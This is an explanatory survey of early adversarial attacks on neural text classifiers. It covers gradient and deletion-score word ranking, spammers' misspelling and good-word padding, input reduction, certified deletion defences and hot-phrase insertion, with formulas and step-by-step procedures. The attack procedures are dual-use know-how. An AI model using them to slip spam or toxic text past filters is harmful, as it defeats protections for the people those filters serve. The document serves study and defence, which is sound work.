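# Misspelling, word deletion and phrase insertion as ways to make adversarial text

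## What an adversarial text is, and why the first ones were made by rules

An adversarial example in text is a passage that someone has altered so that a language-processing model answers wrongly, while a human reader would still give the original answer. Researchers call the change the perturbation and the model under attack the target model. The target model might sort film reviews into positive and negative or decide which emails to block. Adversarial examples matter for security because people try to get past spam filters and toxicity detectors. They also test what a model has learned, since a classifier that switches from "negative" to "positive" over one misspelled adjective was relying on something other than the meaning of the review.

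Researchers borrowed the idea of adversarial examples from image recognition, where a perturbation can be too faint to see. The smallest possible change to a text is a whole character, so the first attacks on neural text classifiers, between 2016 and 2018, used hand-made rules to misspell or delete an important word or to insert a phrase.

### The parts of a text classifier

A neural network computes with numbers, so it must first turn text into them. A word-level model uses a vocabulary, which is a fixed list of words, and a word vector for each entry, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts until words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. For example, in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) built and then attacked a film-review classifier. Its vocabulary held 10,000 words common in reviews, plus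 an unknown-word token for all other words, and each entry had a vector of 128 numbers. A rare surname and a typing error therefore both enter the network as the same 128 numbers.

A character-level model processes text letter by letter, so its vocabulary is little more than the alphabet. Each letter becomes a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the letter. For "c", the 1 is in third place.

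The network outputs a confidence for each label, which is the probability it assigns to that label, and its answer is the label with the highest confidence. The gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, with one number for each input number. Suppose the gradient of the "positive" confidence is 3 at one coordinate and −0.1 at another. Raising the first coordinate by 0.01 then raises the confidence by about 0.03, and raising the second by the same amount lowers it by about 0.001. The gradient is a poor guide to the effect of large changes.

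A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the answers, usually with a confidence score. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, argued that the black-box case is the realistic one, since companies run their classifiers on their own servers. Their example was Google's Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, warned against taking "black-box" too literally, because an attacker still knows what task the classifier performs and can guess from that what kind of data it was trained on and which changes might matter. Someone who misspells "terrible" to fool a review classifier is using this kind of knowledge.

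### The image recipe, and what it did to a motorcycle

The recipe for images that text researchers tried to copy is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the cost, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation is

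$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The method computes the gradient of the cost with respect to every pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes the answer worse. In the best-known demonstration, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the classifier's answer for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon".

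Such tiny steps work because there are so many of them. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, steps of size $\epsilon$ move the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, steps of 0.007 shift the output by 10.5, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

The recipe fails on text at the first step, because a word can't be shifted by a small amount the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Gao and colleagues added that text has no agreed measure of distance to keep small. They used edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. This is a rough substitute, since changing "The film is not funny" to "The film is now funny" reverses the review with a single substitution, the smallest change that edit distance can register.

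Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, applied the image recipe to text anyway, to see what would come out. Their target was a character-level model that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes such as Company, Building and Film. The entry began "The Suzuki DR-Z400 is a dual purpose motorcycle manufactured by Suzuki", and the model correctly filed it under Means of Transportation. The fast gradient sign method did change the answer, to Company. It also turned most of the sentence into this:

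> aisaaadualepurposecmotorcyclecmanufacturedabyaSuzuki

Liang and colleagues called the result unreadable, which is a little strong. Nobody would take it for ordinary English, but every letter of the original is still there, and the only damage is that each space has become a letter. This is probably because of how the model encodes text. A letter's row contains a 1, which a small change elsewhere in the row cannot outweigh. A space is a row of zeros, so even the smallest change is enough to make some letter the largest entry.

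Liang and colleagues also tried changing only the few characters with the largest gradients. The motorcycle entry became "afdual purboce matorcyclebmaaufacturea by Suzuki", which differs from the original by seven characters. A reader can tell that it describes a motorcycle, but can also see immediately that something is wrong with the text. The gradient showed which positions were influential, but not whether the new letters would form words. Liang and colleagues then stopped adding the perturbation directly and instead inserted, modified and removed chosen phrases.

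### Moving through word vectors instead

Word-level models represent words as vectors of numbers, which can be changed by small amounts, but the changed vector may not correspond to a word. Papernot and colleagues had encountered this problem a year earlier. Only 10,001 vectors in their model corresponded to vocabulary entries, and a vector slightly different from the one for "rent" matches none of them.

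Their white-box attack therefore used the gradient to choose replacement words. It picked a word in the review and computed, for each of the 128 numbers in the word's vector, whether raising or lowering that number would weaken the current label. It then replaced the word with the one in the vocabulary whose difference from the original vector best matched that pattern of increases and decreases. If the label had not changed, it went on to another word. This fooled the model on all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews averaging 71 words. The model was weak, right on only 78% of reviews it had not trained on, so the perfect score is better evidence that the search works than that text classifiers in general are fragile.

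In one example from Papernot and colleagues, a negative review began "I wouldn't rent this one", and the attack changed the first word to produce "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". The model then classified the review as positive, but the new sentence was ungrammatical. They acknowledged this problem and left it to future work.

What the method lost in the move from images was $\epsilon$. The sign of the gradient survives as a direction of travel, but the vocabulary decides how far the word travels, and the nearest entry in roughly the right direction may be nowhere near. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, put the difficulty in mathematical terms. If $v$ holds the word vectors of the original text, $v'$ those of the altered text and $C$ the confidence in the label that the attacker wants,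 a gradient method relies on the approximation

$$C(v') \approx C(v) + \nabla C(v)\cdot(v' - v)$$

whose error grows with the square of the distance between $v$ and $v'$. For a panda the distance is tiny and the error hardly matters. For a swapped word it can be large, and Lei and colleagues noted that even synonyms may have vectors some way apart.

Gao and colleagues described the 2016 attack as changing a word's vector slightly, then choosing the real word with the nearest vector, and complained that this can introduce "totally irrelevant words". The published algorithm instead matches signs, but the complaint still holds because neither rule requires the new word to mean anything like the old one. In 2018, Gong and colleagues did use the nearest vector, and applied the method to every word in the text. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) calls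 the results "word-salad outputs".

An attacker who tries replacements without using the gradient has too many to try. If each word of a 20-word sentence has four possible replacements, or can stay as it is, the number of versions is $5^{20}$, about 95 trillion. Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Early attackers therefore used the model's gradients or confidences to choose where to make a change, and a rule that a person had written in advance, with a human reader in mind, to choose what the change would be.

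### Spammers had the rules already

Two of the three rules were old by then. Biggio and Roli date the academic study of such attacks to work on spam filtering in 2004, ten years before work on images made adversarial examples famous. Spammers were already attacking filters by August 2003, when the programmer Paul Graham, whose essays had popularised statistical spam filters, surveyed their tricks.

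These filters mostly used a method called naive Bayes, which scores a message by adding up one number per word:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

Words more common in spam raise the total, words more common in legitimate mail lower it, and the filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Graham (2003) observed in *So Far, So Good* that a spammer has two ways to lower such a total, using fewer bad words or adding more good ones.

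Spammers misspelled words so that their messages contained fewer of the words filters associated with spam. Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a report on a talk by the filter author John Graham-Cumming, pointed out that most recipients know what "V1agra" means while simple word-blocking software might not. The trick backfired against statistical filters. In Paul Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" one of 0.9998, because legitimate senders never write "V1agra". (Graham conceded that the gap would be smaller for most people, since much of his mail was about spam and mentioned the drug innocently.) The filter gave each new spelling its own entry once it had seen enough examples. A neural model with a fixed vocabulary cannot add entries this way, which is a large part of why misspelling, a failure in 2003, looked promising again fifteen years later.

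Adding innocent words worked better, provided the spammer chose them well. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, padded one short spam message with random words and tested 1,000 versions of each length on two filters. With 100 words from a dictionary, the filter SpamBayes classified none of the versions as legitimate and 978 as unsure. With 100 words from a list of common English words, it classified 943 as legitimate. The other filter, CRM114, caught every version.

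Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on half a million Hotmail messages and worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, since so much spam already contained them. Fewer than 150 words were enough if they were frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam. When the attacker could send test messages, 30 words were enough. To find them, the attacker first edits a legitimate message one word at a time towards a spam message, until a single word makes the difference between "legitimate" and "spam". The attacker then adds each candidate word to the version that the filter only just blocks, and any word that gets it through is a good one. This is in effect a black-box attack. Later tests on naive Bayes and support vector machine filters, summarised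 in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), also found that adding or substituting words cut accuracy significantly, while splitting and disguising words had limited effects.

Spammers were also limited in how far they could alter a message, because it still had to sell the product once it got past the filter. Later researchers had to state such a limit explicitly. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which every alteration has a cost to the spammer, who stops altering a message when the cost exceeds the gain from getting it through. The limit was loose, however. A hundred stray words under an advertisement did not hurt sales, so spammers had no reason to care about good prose.

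### What makes an adversarial text valid

Without such a limit the attack is trivial, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing a bad review with a good one. Liang and colleagues asked that readers not notice the perturbation and that the text keep its meaning and usefulness. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) set out the three requirements used as definitions here. Human-prediction consistency means that people give the altered text the same label as the original. Semantic similarity is how close the altered text's meaning is to the original's. Grammaticality means that the altered text follows the rules of the language.

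The examples below alter an invented review, "The plot was dull from start to finish", which any reader would label negative. We assume that each alteration makes a classifier label the review positive.

| Altered sentence | People still say "negative" | Same meaning | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot was tedious from start to finish. | yes | yes | yes |
| The plot was dullness from start to finish. | yes | yes | no |
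| The acting was dull from start to finish. | yes | no | yes |
| The plot was subtle from start to finish. | no | no | yes |

The sentence about the subtle plot is not an adversarial example, because the attacker has written a different review and the classifier is right to call it positive. Human-prediction consistency is therefore part of the definition. The other two requirements concern how good an example is, and how much they matter depends on the task. Swapping the plot for the acting does no harm if the only question is whether the reviewer liked the film, but it matters a great deal if the question is what the reviewer disliked.

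"Excellent wouldn't rent this one" has much the same problem as the sentence with "dullness". Most people would still call the review negative, but most would notice that it is not a grammatical sentence. A reader would also still file the motorcycle text under transport, even though "purboce" is not an English word.

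## Deleting words: from explaining a model to fooling it, 2016 to 2018

Deleting a word is the simplest way to change a text, because the only choice is which word to delete. Researchers first used deletion on neural text classifiers to explain their answers. If deleting "dull" from a review changes the answer, the answer depended on "dull". Within a year, other researchers were measuring the effect of deletions in the same way to decide which words to attack. This caused trouble, because a deletion that explains an answer well tends to remove the reason a person would have given for it.

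### Erasing words to explain an answer

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed explaining a network by removing part of it or its input and measuring how much worse the network performs. The part could be one number in a word vector, one unit inside the network or a whole word. To test the removal of words, they trained three classifiers to rate sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

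Let $S(e,c) = -\log P(c \mid e)$ be the loss on a text $e$ whose correct label is $c$. It is zero when the model is certain of the right label and grows as confidence in that label falls. Let $S(e,c,\neg w)$ be the loss after erasing the word $w$. The importance of $w$ is the relative change, averaged over the set $E$ of test texts that contain the word:

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{S(e,c,\neg w) - S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}$$

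(Li and colleagues print the two terms on top in the opposite order, but their tables give positive scores to words whose loss does damage, as the order here does.)

In the most accurate of the three classifiers, "masterpiece" had the highest score, 104. A word would get that score if erasing it cut the model's confidence in the right label from 99% to about 35%. A fall from 50% to 35% would score only about 0.5, so the measure depends heavily on the model's initial confidence. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. One positive review advised readers to skip work to see the film, and erasing "skip" reduced the loss by 83%.

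Li and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of words $D$ whose removal changes the label $L$:

$$\min_{D} |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e$$

A review of 120 words has $2^{120}$ subsets, far too many to try. They therefore trained a second network to go through the text and decide, word by word, what to remove, while the classifier stayed fixed. They used reinforcement learning, which samples decisions and makes the ones that earned a high reward more probable. The reward was $1/|D|$ if the label changed and 0 if it did not, so changing the label with two deletions earned 0.5 and changing it with ten earned 0.1. A penalty for switching between keeping and removing words within a sentence encouraged the network to remove whole phrases.

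Li and colleagues tried this on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, in which guests rate value, rooms, service and location separately from 1 to 5. In one review, the guest liked the clean room and friendly staff but complained about the price and an extra daily charge for internet access. A good explanation of the value rating would consist only of the complaints about money. The researchers reported that the method found phrases specific to each rating. It worked better on a memory network, a classifier that weights the words and sentences it draws on, than on a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text word by word in both directions. With the LSTM, it had to delete more words and sometimes removed remarks about other aspects of the hotel.

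The evidence for this is four printed reviews, with no count of how often the method succeeded. The LSTM was also a poor classifier. It got about 30% of room ratings right, while random guessing among the five possible ratings would get 20%. Its clumsier explanations may only reflect how little it had learned.

In a footnote, Li and colleagues compared their method with adversarial examples, which are also made by finding a minimal change that alters a network's decision. They noted that adversarial examples expose a model's flaws and usually look almost the same as real inputs, so they are poorly suited to explaining decisions. Erasure also removes whole words, while the image methods make small changes to numbers. The difference in purpose matters more here, because a good explanation deletes the words a person would have pointed to, while a good attack deletes only words a person can do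 without.

### The deletion score as a guide for attackers

Attackers took over the score for a single word and mostly simplified it. The usual importance score is the plain fall in confidence when one word is missing:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the model's confidence in its current label $y$ for the text $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word. A black-box attacker can compute this for every word in an $n$-word text with $n+1$ queries.

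Liang and colleagues used a version of this score against the character-level model that had classified the Suzuki motorcycle as Means of Transportation. They started with a 70-word encyclopedia entry on *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, a 1978 British television series, which the model classified as Film with 95.5% confidence. They replaced each word in turn with a run of spaces of the same length and recorded the new confidence.

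| Masked word | Confidence in Film | Importance score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95.5% | |
| Edward (first word) | 98.2% | −2.7 |
| British | 68.6% | 26.9 |
| television | 53.3% | 42.2 |

They masked words instead of deleting them because a character-level model can be sensitive to the layout of the text, and deleting a word moves every later letter to a new position. Confidence was 68.6% with "British" masked and 60.5% with it deleted, so a word's apparent importance depends partly on how the attacker removes it.

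The answer was Film either way. Liang and colleagues deleted only inessential adjectives and adverbs, and found that deletion usually had to be combined with insertion or misspelling to change the label. Their masking test was more useful than their deletions because it showed where to make the other changes. Gao and colleagues also scored words first, using their own functions, and then misspelled the highest-scoring ones. Jin and colleagues ranked words by the effect of deleting each one, then replaced words with synonyms.

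### Delete an adverb, else insert one, else replace

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, made deletion the first choice of an automatic attack. They score each word by how much the classifier's confidence in the original label falls when the word is deleted. If the deletion changes the label, the score is instead the old confidence in the old label plus the new confidence in the new one. For example, if deleting a word takes a review from 90% positive to 60% positive, the word scores 0.3. If the review becomes 60% negative, the word scores 1.5. For long reviews they estimated the scores from the gradient, which makes the attack white-box.

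The attack then works through the words from the highest score down:

1. If the word is an adverb and its score is high, delete it.
2. Otherwise, collect candidate words and pick the one that contributes least to the current label. If the original word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, insert the candidate in front of it.
3. Otherwise, replace the word with the candidate.
4. Run the classifier again. Stop if the label has changed, and go on to the next word if it has not.

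Samanta and Mehta deleted adverbs first because a sentence usually remains grammatical without them. But deleting an adverb such as "never" or "barely" can change the sentence's meaning.

The candidates included synonyms, and misspellings that are also real words, such as "god" for "good". The most original candidates were keywords tied to a film's genre. "The movie was hilarious" is praise for a comedy but a complaint about a horror film. The attack therefore looked for words that signal one opinion in reviews generally and the opposite opinion within the genre. A reader who knows the genre would understand such a word as it is used there, but the classifier had no information about genre and would give the word its usual meaning.

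On film reviews from the website IMDB, the attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 74.53% to 32.55%, or to 57.31% without the genre keywords. It changed the label of 90.64% of reviews with the keywords and 42.76% without them. Accuracy stayed above 30% despite the 90.64% success rate probably because the algorithm starts from the classifier's own label, not the correct one. It therefore also changes the label of reviews that the classifier had got wrong, and with only two labels this makes them right. If it changed right and wrong answers equally often, about 30% of the final answers would be correct, most of them on reviews that the classifier had originally got wrong.

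Samanta and Mehta used the language-processing library spaCy to measure how close the altered reviews were in meaning to the originals. The average similarity was 0.92 with the genre keywords and 0.97 without. High scores are easy to get because spaCy by default compares the average of the word vectors in each text, so changing a few words in a long review barely affects the result. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" also tend to have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences. Samanta and Mehta did not test the altered reviews with human readers.

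The printed examples are less reassuring than the similarity score. In a positive review of a vampire film, the attack changed "this one is a real winner" to "a real whiner" and "an interesting 2 hours" to "an 2 hours". Deleting "interesting" broke the method's own rule, because the word is an adjective, and the leftover "an" shows that something is missing. Most readers would probably still call the review positive, because it goes on to recommend the film to vampire lovers, but the attack had turned its clearest praise into a complaint. In a negative review, "plotless comedy" became "plotless funny". The same review said that the stories never formed "a meaningful whole", which became "a greatly meaningful whole".

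Retraining the classifier on altered reviews raised its accuracy on such reviews to 78.46%, higher than its original accuracy on normal ones. The attack was weaker on a second task, guessing from a tweet whether the author was male or female. It cut accuracy there from 63.43% to 50.10%, but the classifier had started out not much better than chance.

### The words that people need too

In both papers, the words with the highest deletion scores are mostly the ones that tell a person what the reviewer thought. Li and colleagues list "greatest", "wonderful", "worst" and "excellent" among the words their classifiers depended on. The classifiers therefore relied mostly on sensible evidence, which makes them harder to fool by deletion, because deleting these words also removes much of what tells a person the reviewer's opinion.

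Deleting "dull" from the review "The plot was dull from start to finish" would probably change a classifier's answer, but it leaves "The plot was from start to finish", which is ungrammatical and contains no opinion. People could no longer confidently label it negative, so it is not an adversarial example. Deleting "from start to finish" instead leaves a good sentence with the same opinion, and a reasonable classifier would still call it negative. Deletion can only succeed where the model depends on a word that people do not need to choose the label. "British" in the television entry is such a word, because the entry still describes a series without it, but deleting it alone lowered the model's confidence without changing the label.

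Deleting words constrains an attacker more than misspelling or replacing them. A reader can recover "dull" from "dulll", or get the same opinion from "tedious", but can only guess a deleted word from its context. Deletion is easier in long texts than in short ones, because a review that states its verdict five times can lose one of them and still convey it.

To explain why adverbs matter, Samanta and Mehta observe that "The movie was fair" could be praise or criticism, and suggest that "The movie was extremely fair" would count as criticism. They argue that the new sentence is adversarial if "extremely" makes little difference to the classifier. This failure, in which the prediction stays the same although the human reading changes, differs from the one their algorithm searches for, which is a change in the prediction.

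### Deleting the words that do not matter

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied this opposite failure using only deletions. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word with the lowest importance score and recomputes the scores, as long as the model's answer stays the same. If the scores reflect what matters, the remaining words should be the important ones.

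To avoid running the model once for every word, they approximated each word's score with the dot product of its vector and the gradient at that word. One forward and backward pass through the network gives the scores for all words, and they report that this method selected the same words for removal as the exhaustive calculation. To reach the shortest texts, they also used beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions at each step.

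Feng and colleagues tested models on three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a passage. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

One SQuAD passage describes how Nikola Tesla used money from John Jacob Astor IV to fund experiments in Colorado Springs. Input reduction cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, the first sentence described a man and a woman dancing in the street. The second, "Two man is dancing on the street", shrank to "dancing", which the model still classified as a contradiction. On average the reduced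 questions and sentences had between 1.5 and 2.3 words, depending on the task.

In another example, a passage says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. The model gave "Broncos" the lowest importance score of any word, so input reduction removed it first. The question no longer specified a team, but the model still chose the Broncos' practice ground with about 90% confidence.

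For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the models had answered correctly. They gave the original versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. They then retrained the models as described below, reduced the texts again and repeated the test.

| Task | People's accuracy, original text | Reduced text | Reduced text, after retraining the model |
|---|---|---|---|
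| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 |

(The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. The others are percentages.) The models' answers had not changed, because the method stops deleting words before they do. Workers also compared each reduced text with one of the same length that Feng and colleagues had made by deleting words at random. Their preferences were close to even in SQuAD and SNLI, but in VQA they clearly favoured the reduced text, choosing it 61.60% of the time.

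These texts completely fail the test of human-prediction consistency, but the fault is in the model. An adversarial example changes the model's answer but not people's, and input reduction does the reverse. Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence. Training rewards a model for being sure of the right answer on normal texts and never shows it a text on which it should be unsure. The problem also appeared in a model with a different design, which gave the same answer to 81.3% of the reduced SNLI sentences they tested, 50 from each class.

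Their retraining addressed this directly. It rewarded the model for high confidence in the right label on normal texts $x$, and for spreading its confidence evenly over the labels on reduced texts $\tilde{x}$:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when all labels are equally probable, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. Accuracy on normal texts barely changed. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the average length of reduced SQuAD questions rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words. People did better on the new reduced texts in four of the five rows of the table, but in most rows they still did far worse than on the originals. Retraining on randomly shortened texts did not help.

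Importance scores can change abruptly after a single deletion, even of a word that seems unimportant. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in one step. Samanta and Mehta's attack ranks all words once and then works down the list, so its ranking may be wrong after the first change.

### Making models notice missing words

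Input reduction can show that a model is too confident on a shortened version of a text, but failing to find such a version proves little, since the number of possible versions doubles with each additional word. In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried to prove that no such version exists. They required that the model never become more confident in its answer, whichever words are deleted. For a fifth of the SNLI test set, they could delete 78% or more of the words in the first sentence without the confidence falling.

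Their method computes lower and upper limits for every number in the network that hold for all possible deletions at once, and carries these limits through to the output. If the upper limit on the confidence is below the confidence on the full text, the requirement holds. The limits are wider than necessary, so the method can miss cases where the requirement holds. With standard training, it verified 2.8% of test examples. Building the limits into the training raised this to 18.4%, on a model that was already about five points less accurate than the best of its time.

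A more direct approach is to train the model on texts with parts missing. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022) trained question-answering models on intact texts with the normal answers, and on texts with a deletion for which the correct response was "unknown". The models then responded "unknown" to more than 90% of the texts with deletions, and did as well as before on intact ones. This supports Feng and colleagues' diagnosis, since the models could learn to withhold an answer when trained to do so.

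### Guarantees against word deletion

Other researchers have tried to guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same when an attacker deletes words. Most of this work uses randomized smoothing, in which the defender makes thousands of copies of the text, deletes words at random from each, and takes the classifier's most common answer. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies this to classifiers with any number of labels, deleting each word with the same fixed probability.

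The reason it works takes only a few lines. Suppose each word disappears with probability $p$, and a share $\mu$ of the copies get the winning label. An attacker now deletes $r$ words before submitting the text. In a fraction $p^r$ of the copies of the original, chance had already removed the same $r$ words, and those copies look exactly like copies of the attacked text. Even if all the other copies voted for the winning label, these must still have supplied the remaining votes, so the label's share $\mu'$ on the attacked text satisfies

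$$\mu' \ge \frac{\mu - 1 + p^r}{p^r}$$

With two labels, a deletion rate of 90% and a 95% vote, the winning label's share of the vote stays above half until the attacker has deleted more than 21 words. The guarantee also covers replaced words, but these are harder to defend against because the random deletion has to remove the new words as well as the old ones. The lower limit on the share is then $\mu - 1 + p^r$, and the guarantee covers at most 5 replacements. The number of changes that a guarantee covers is called its certified radius.

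A high deletion rate therefore gives stronger guarantees, at the price of classifying each copy from a tenth of its words. Long texts can afford this better than short ones. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, made the deletion rate depend on the length of the text:

$$\psi(x) = \max\left(p_{\text{min}},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of words, $p_{\text{min}}$ is the minimum deletion rate and $k$ is roughly the number of words kept in a long text. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so a minimum rate of 90% gives $k = 23$. A 500-word review then loses about 95% of its words in each copy, and a 100-word review loses 90%.

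Across four tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, the new methods increased the average certified radius by over 50% compared with earlier ones, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of altered texts covered by a guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That increase corresponds to only four or five extra words, because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and a few hundred positions give roughly ten million ways to make each additional change.

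In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) gave a separate guarantee for deletion, using random noise that replaces word vectors with zeros and shuffles the word order. Their classifiers were both correct and certified on 84.8% to 94.6% of test texts, depending on the dataset, the model and the amount of noise. They also used input reduction as an attack, which cut the accuracy of undefended classifiers by 51.78% on average. On shortened texts that had fooled those classifiers, the defended classifiers were correct and certified 77.1% of the time.

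Zhang and colleagues asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT whether the shortened texts still meant the same as the originals. It judged 73% to 78% of the successful ones to be similar in meaning. This is weak evidence that people would agree, because the researchers had already filtered the texts by an automatic similarity measure, and a language model may overlook missing words for the same reasons a classifier does.

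The guarantees are also in tension with Feng and colleagues' results. Smoothing trains a classifier to give the original label to texts that have lost most of their words, whereas Feng and colleagues trained theirs to make low-confidence predictions on such texts. Either can be reasonable, depending on the task. A long review usually repeats its verdict, so a tenth of its words may be enough to identify that verdict, but a question about the Broncos can't be answered if the word "Broncos" is missing.

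The method has trouble when the correct label of a long text depends on one word. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance, which they count in words, is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning, and Welbl and colleagues note that deleting "not" can change what a sentence means. At a deletion rate of 90%, a single "not" survives in only a tenth of the copies, so it can shift the vote by at most ten percentage points. If the "not" changes the correct label but the vote is not close, the classifier gives both versions the same label and gets one of them wrong.

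## Inserting phrases into texts to be classified, 2017

Inserting a phrase avoids the main drawback of deletion because it keeps every word that a person relied on to choose the label. The attacker has to find words that move the classifier towards another label, then fit them into a sentence that a reader will accept. Liang and colleagues found the words by computer and wrote the sentences by hand. They also misspelled and removed words, which let them insert less. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, calls their method TextFool, which is easily confused with TextFooler, the synonym attack of Jin and colleagues.

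### Collecting the phrases of a class

The main target was the character-level model that had misclassified the Suzuki motorcycle. Its training set held 560,000 encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, an average of 40,000 per class. To find the phrases that influence the model most in each class, Liang and colleagues put every training entry through the same steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cost for the entry's correct label, with one number for each position in each letter's row.
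2. Keep the 50 characters with the largest gradients.
3. Keep every word that contains at least three of those characters.
4. Join kept words that stand next to each other into a phrase. A kept word without a kept neighbour counts as a phrase by itself.
5. Count how often each phrase turns up among the entries of each class.

Liang and colleagues call the most frequent results hot training phrases. For Building, the list starts with "historic" (7,279 times), "building" (4,954), "church" (3,978) and "Register" (3,418). "Register" probably comes from the National Register of Historic Places, the American list of protected sites. A person would learn little from it about whether an entry describes a building, but it is common in this data. The list also includes "is a" and "is", which the steps above cannot produce, since neither "is" nor "a" has three letters. The program may also have counted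 the spaces around a word.

The ranking uses the size of the gradient and ignores its sign, so it finds words that matter to the model without showing whether they raise or lower a class's score. For a word-level model of product reviews, "not" ranked seventh among the phrases for positive reviews and first among those for negative ones. The count also ignores how influential a phrase is in other classes. Lowd and Meek's earlier work on spam showed why this comparison matters. Getting half of the blocked messages through took roughly 850 to 2,100 added words when the words were chosen only because they were common in English, usually far more than when they were also rare in spam. These flaws probably did little harm here, because a person chose from the list and could skip "not" and "is a".

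An attacker without access to gradients can collect similar lists by masking words and measuring how much the classifier's confidence falls. Liang and colleagues did this for the whole training set, keeping one word per entry, and found that about 80% of the phrases matched those from the gradient method. On product reviews, the two printed top-ten lists share eight entries for negative reviews and seven for positive ones. Each method also found useful words that the other missed, such as "terrible" with gradients and "charming" with masking. The masking version still needs the training set and the model's confidences, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and few outsiders would have both. On a desktop computer, the gradient version took 116 hours for all 14 classes and the masking version took 107, but an attacker only has to do this once.

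### From one adjective to an invented film role

To attack a particular entry, Liang and colleagues ran the same gradient calculation on that entry alone to find its "hot sample phrases", the phrases with the most influence on its current label. They took the words to insert from the class lists and used the hot sample phrases to decide where to put them.

Liang and colleagues inserted the word "historic" into an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange, just before the influential phrase "principal stock exchange of Uganda. It was founded". The model's answer changed from Company, with 99.7% confidence, to Building, with 88.6%. The position may have helped, since this model computes on short runs of characters and an insertion breaks up a run that supported the old label. The new sentence is grammatical, but "historic" is an odd description of an exchange that opened in January 1998.

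Inserting one word was often not enough to change the classification, and inserting several separate words would have made the entry hard to read. Liang and colleagues therefore borrowed from natural-language watermarking, which hides a mark of ownership in a text by rewording it. Watermarkers swap synonyms, introduce typing errors and add phrases that can be removed without losing meaning. Liang and colleagues used this last technique to put several hot training phrases into one clause.

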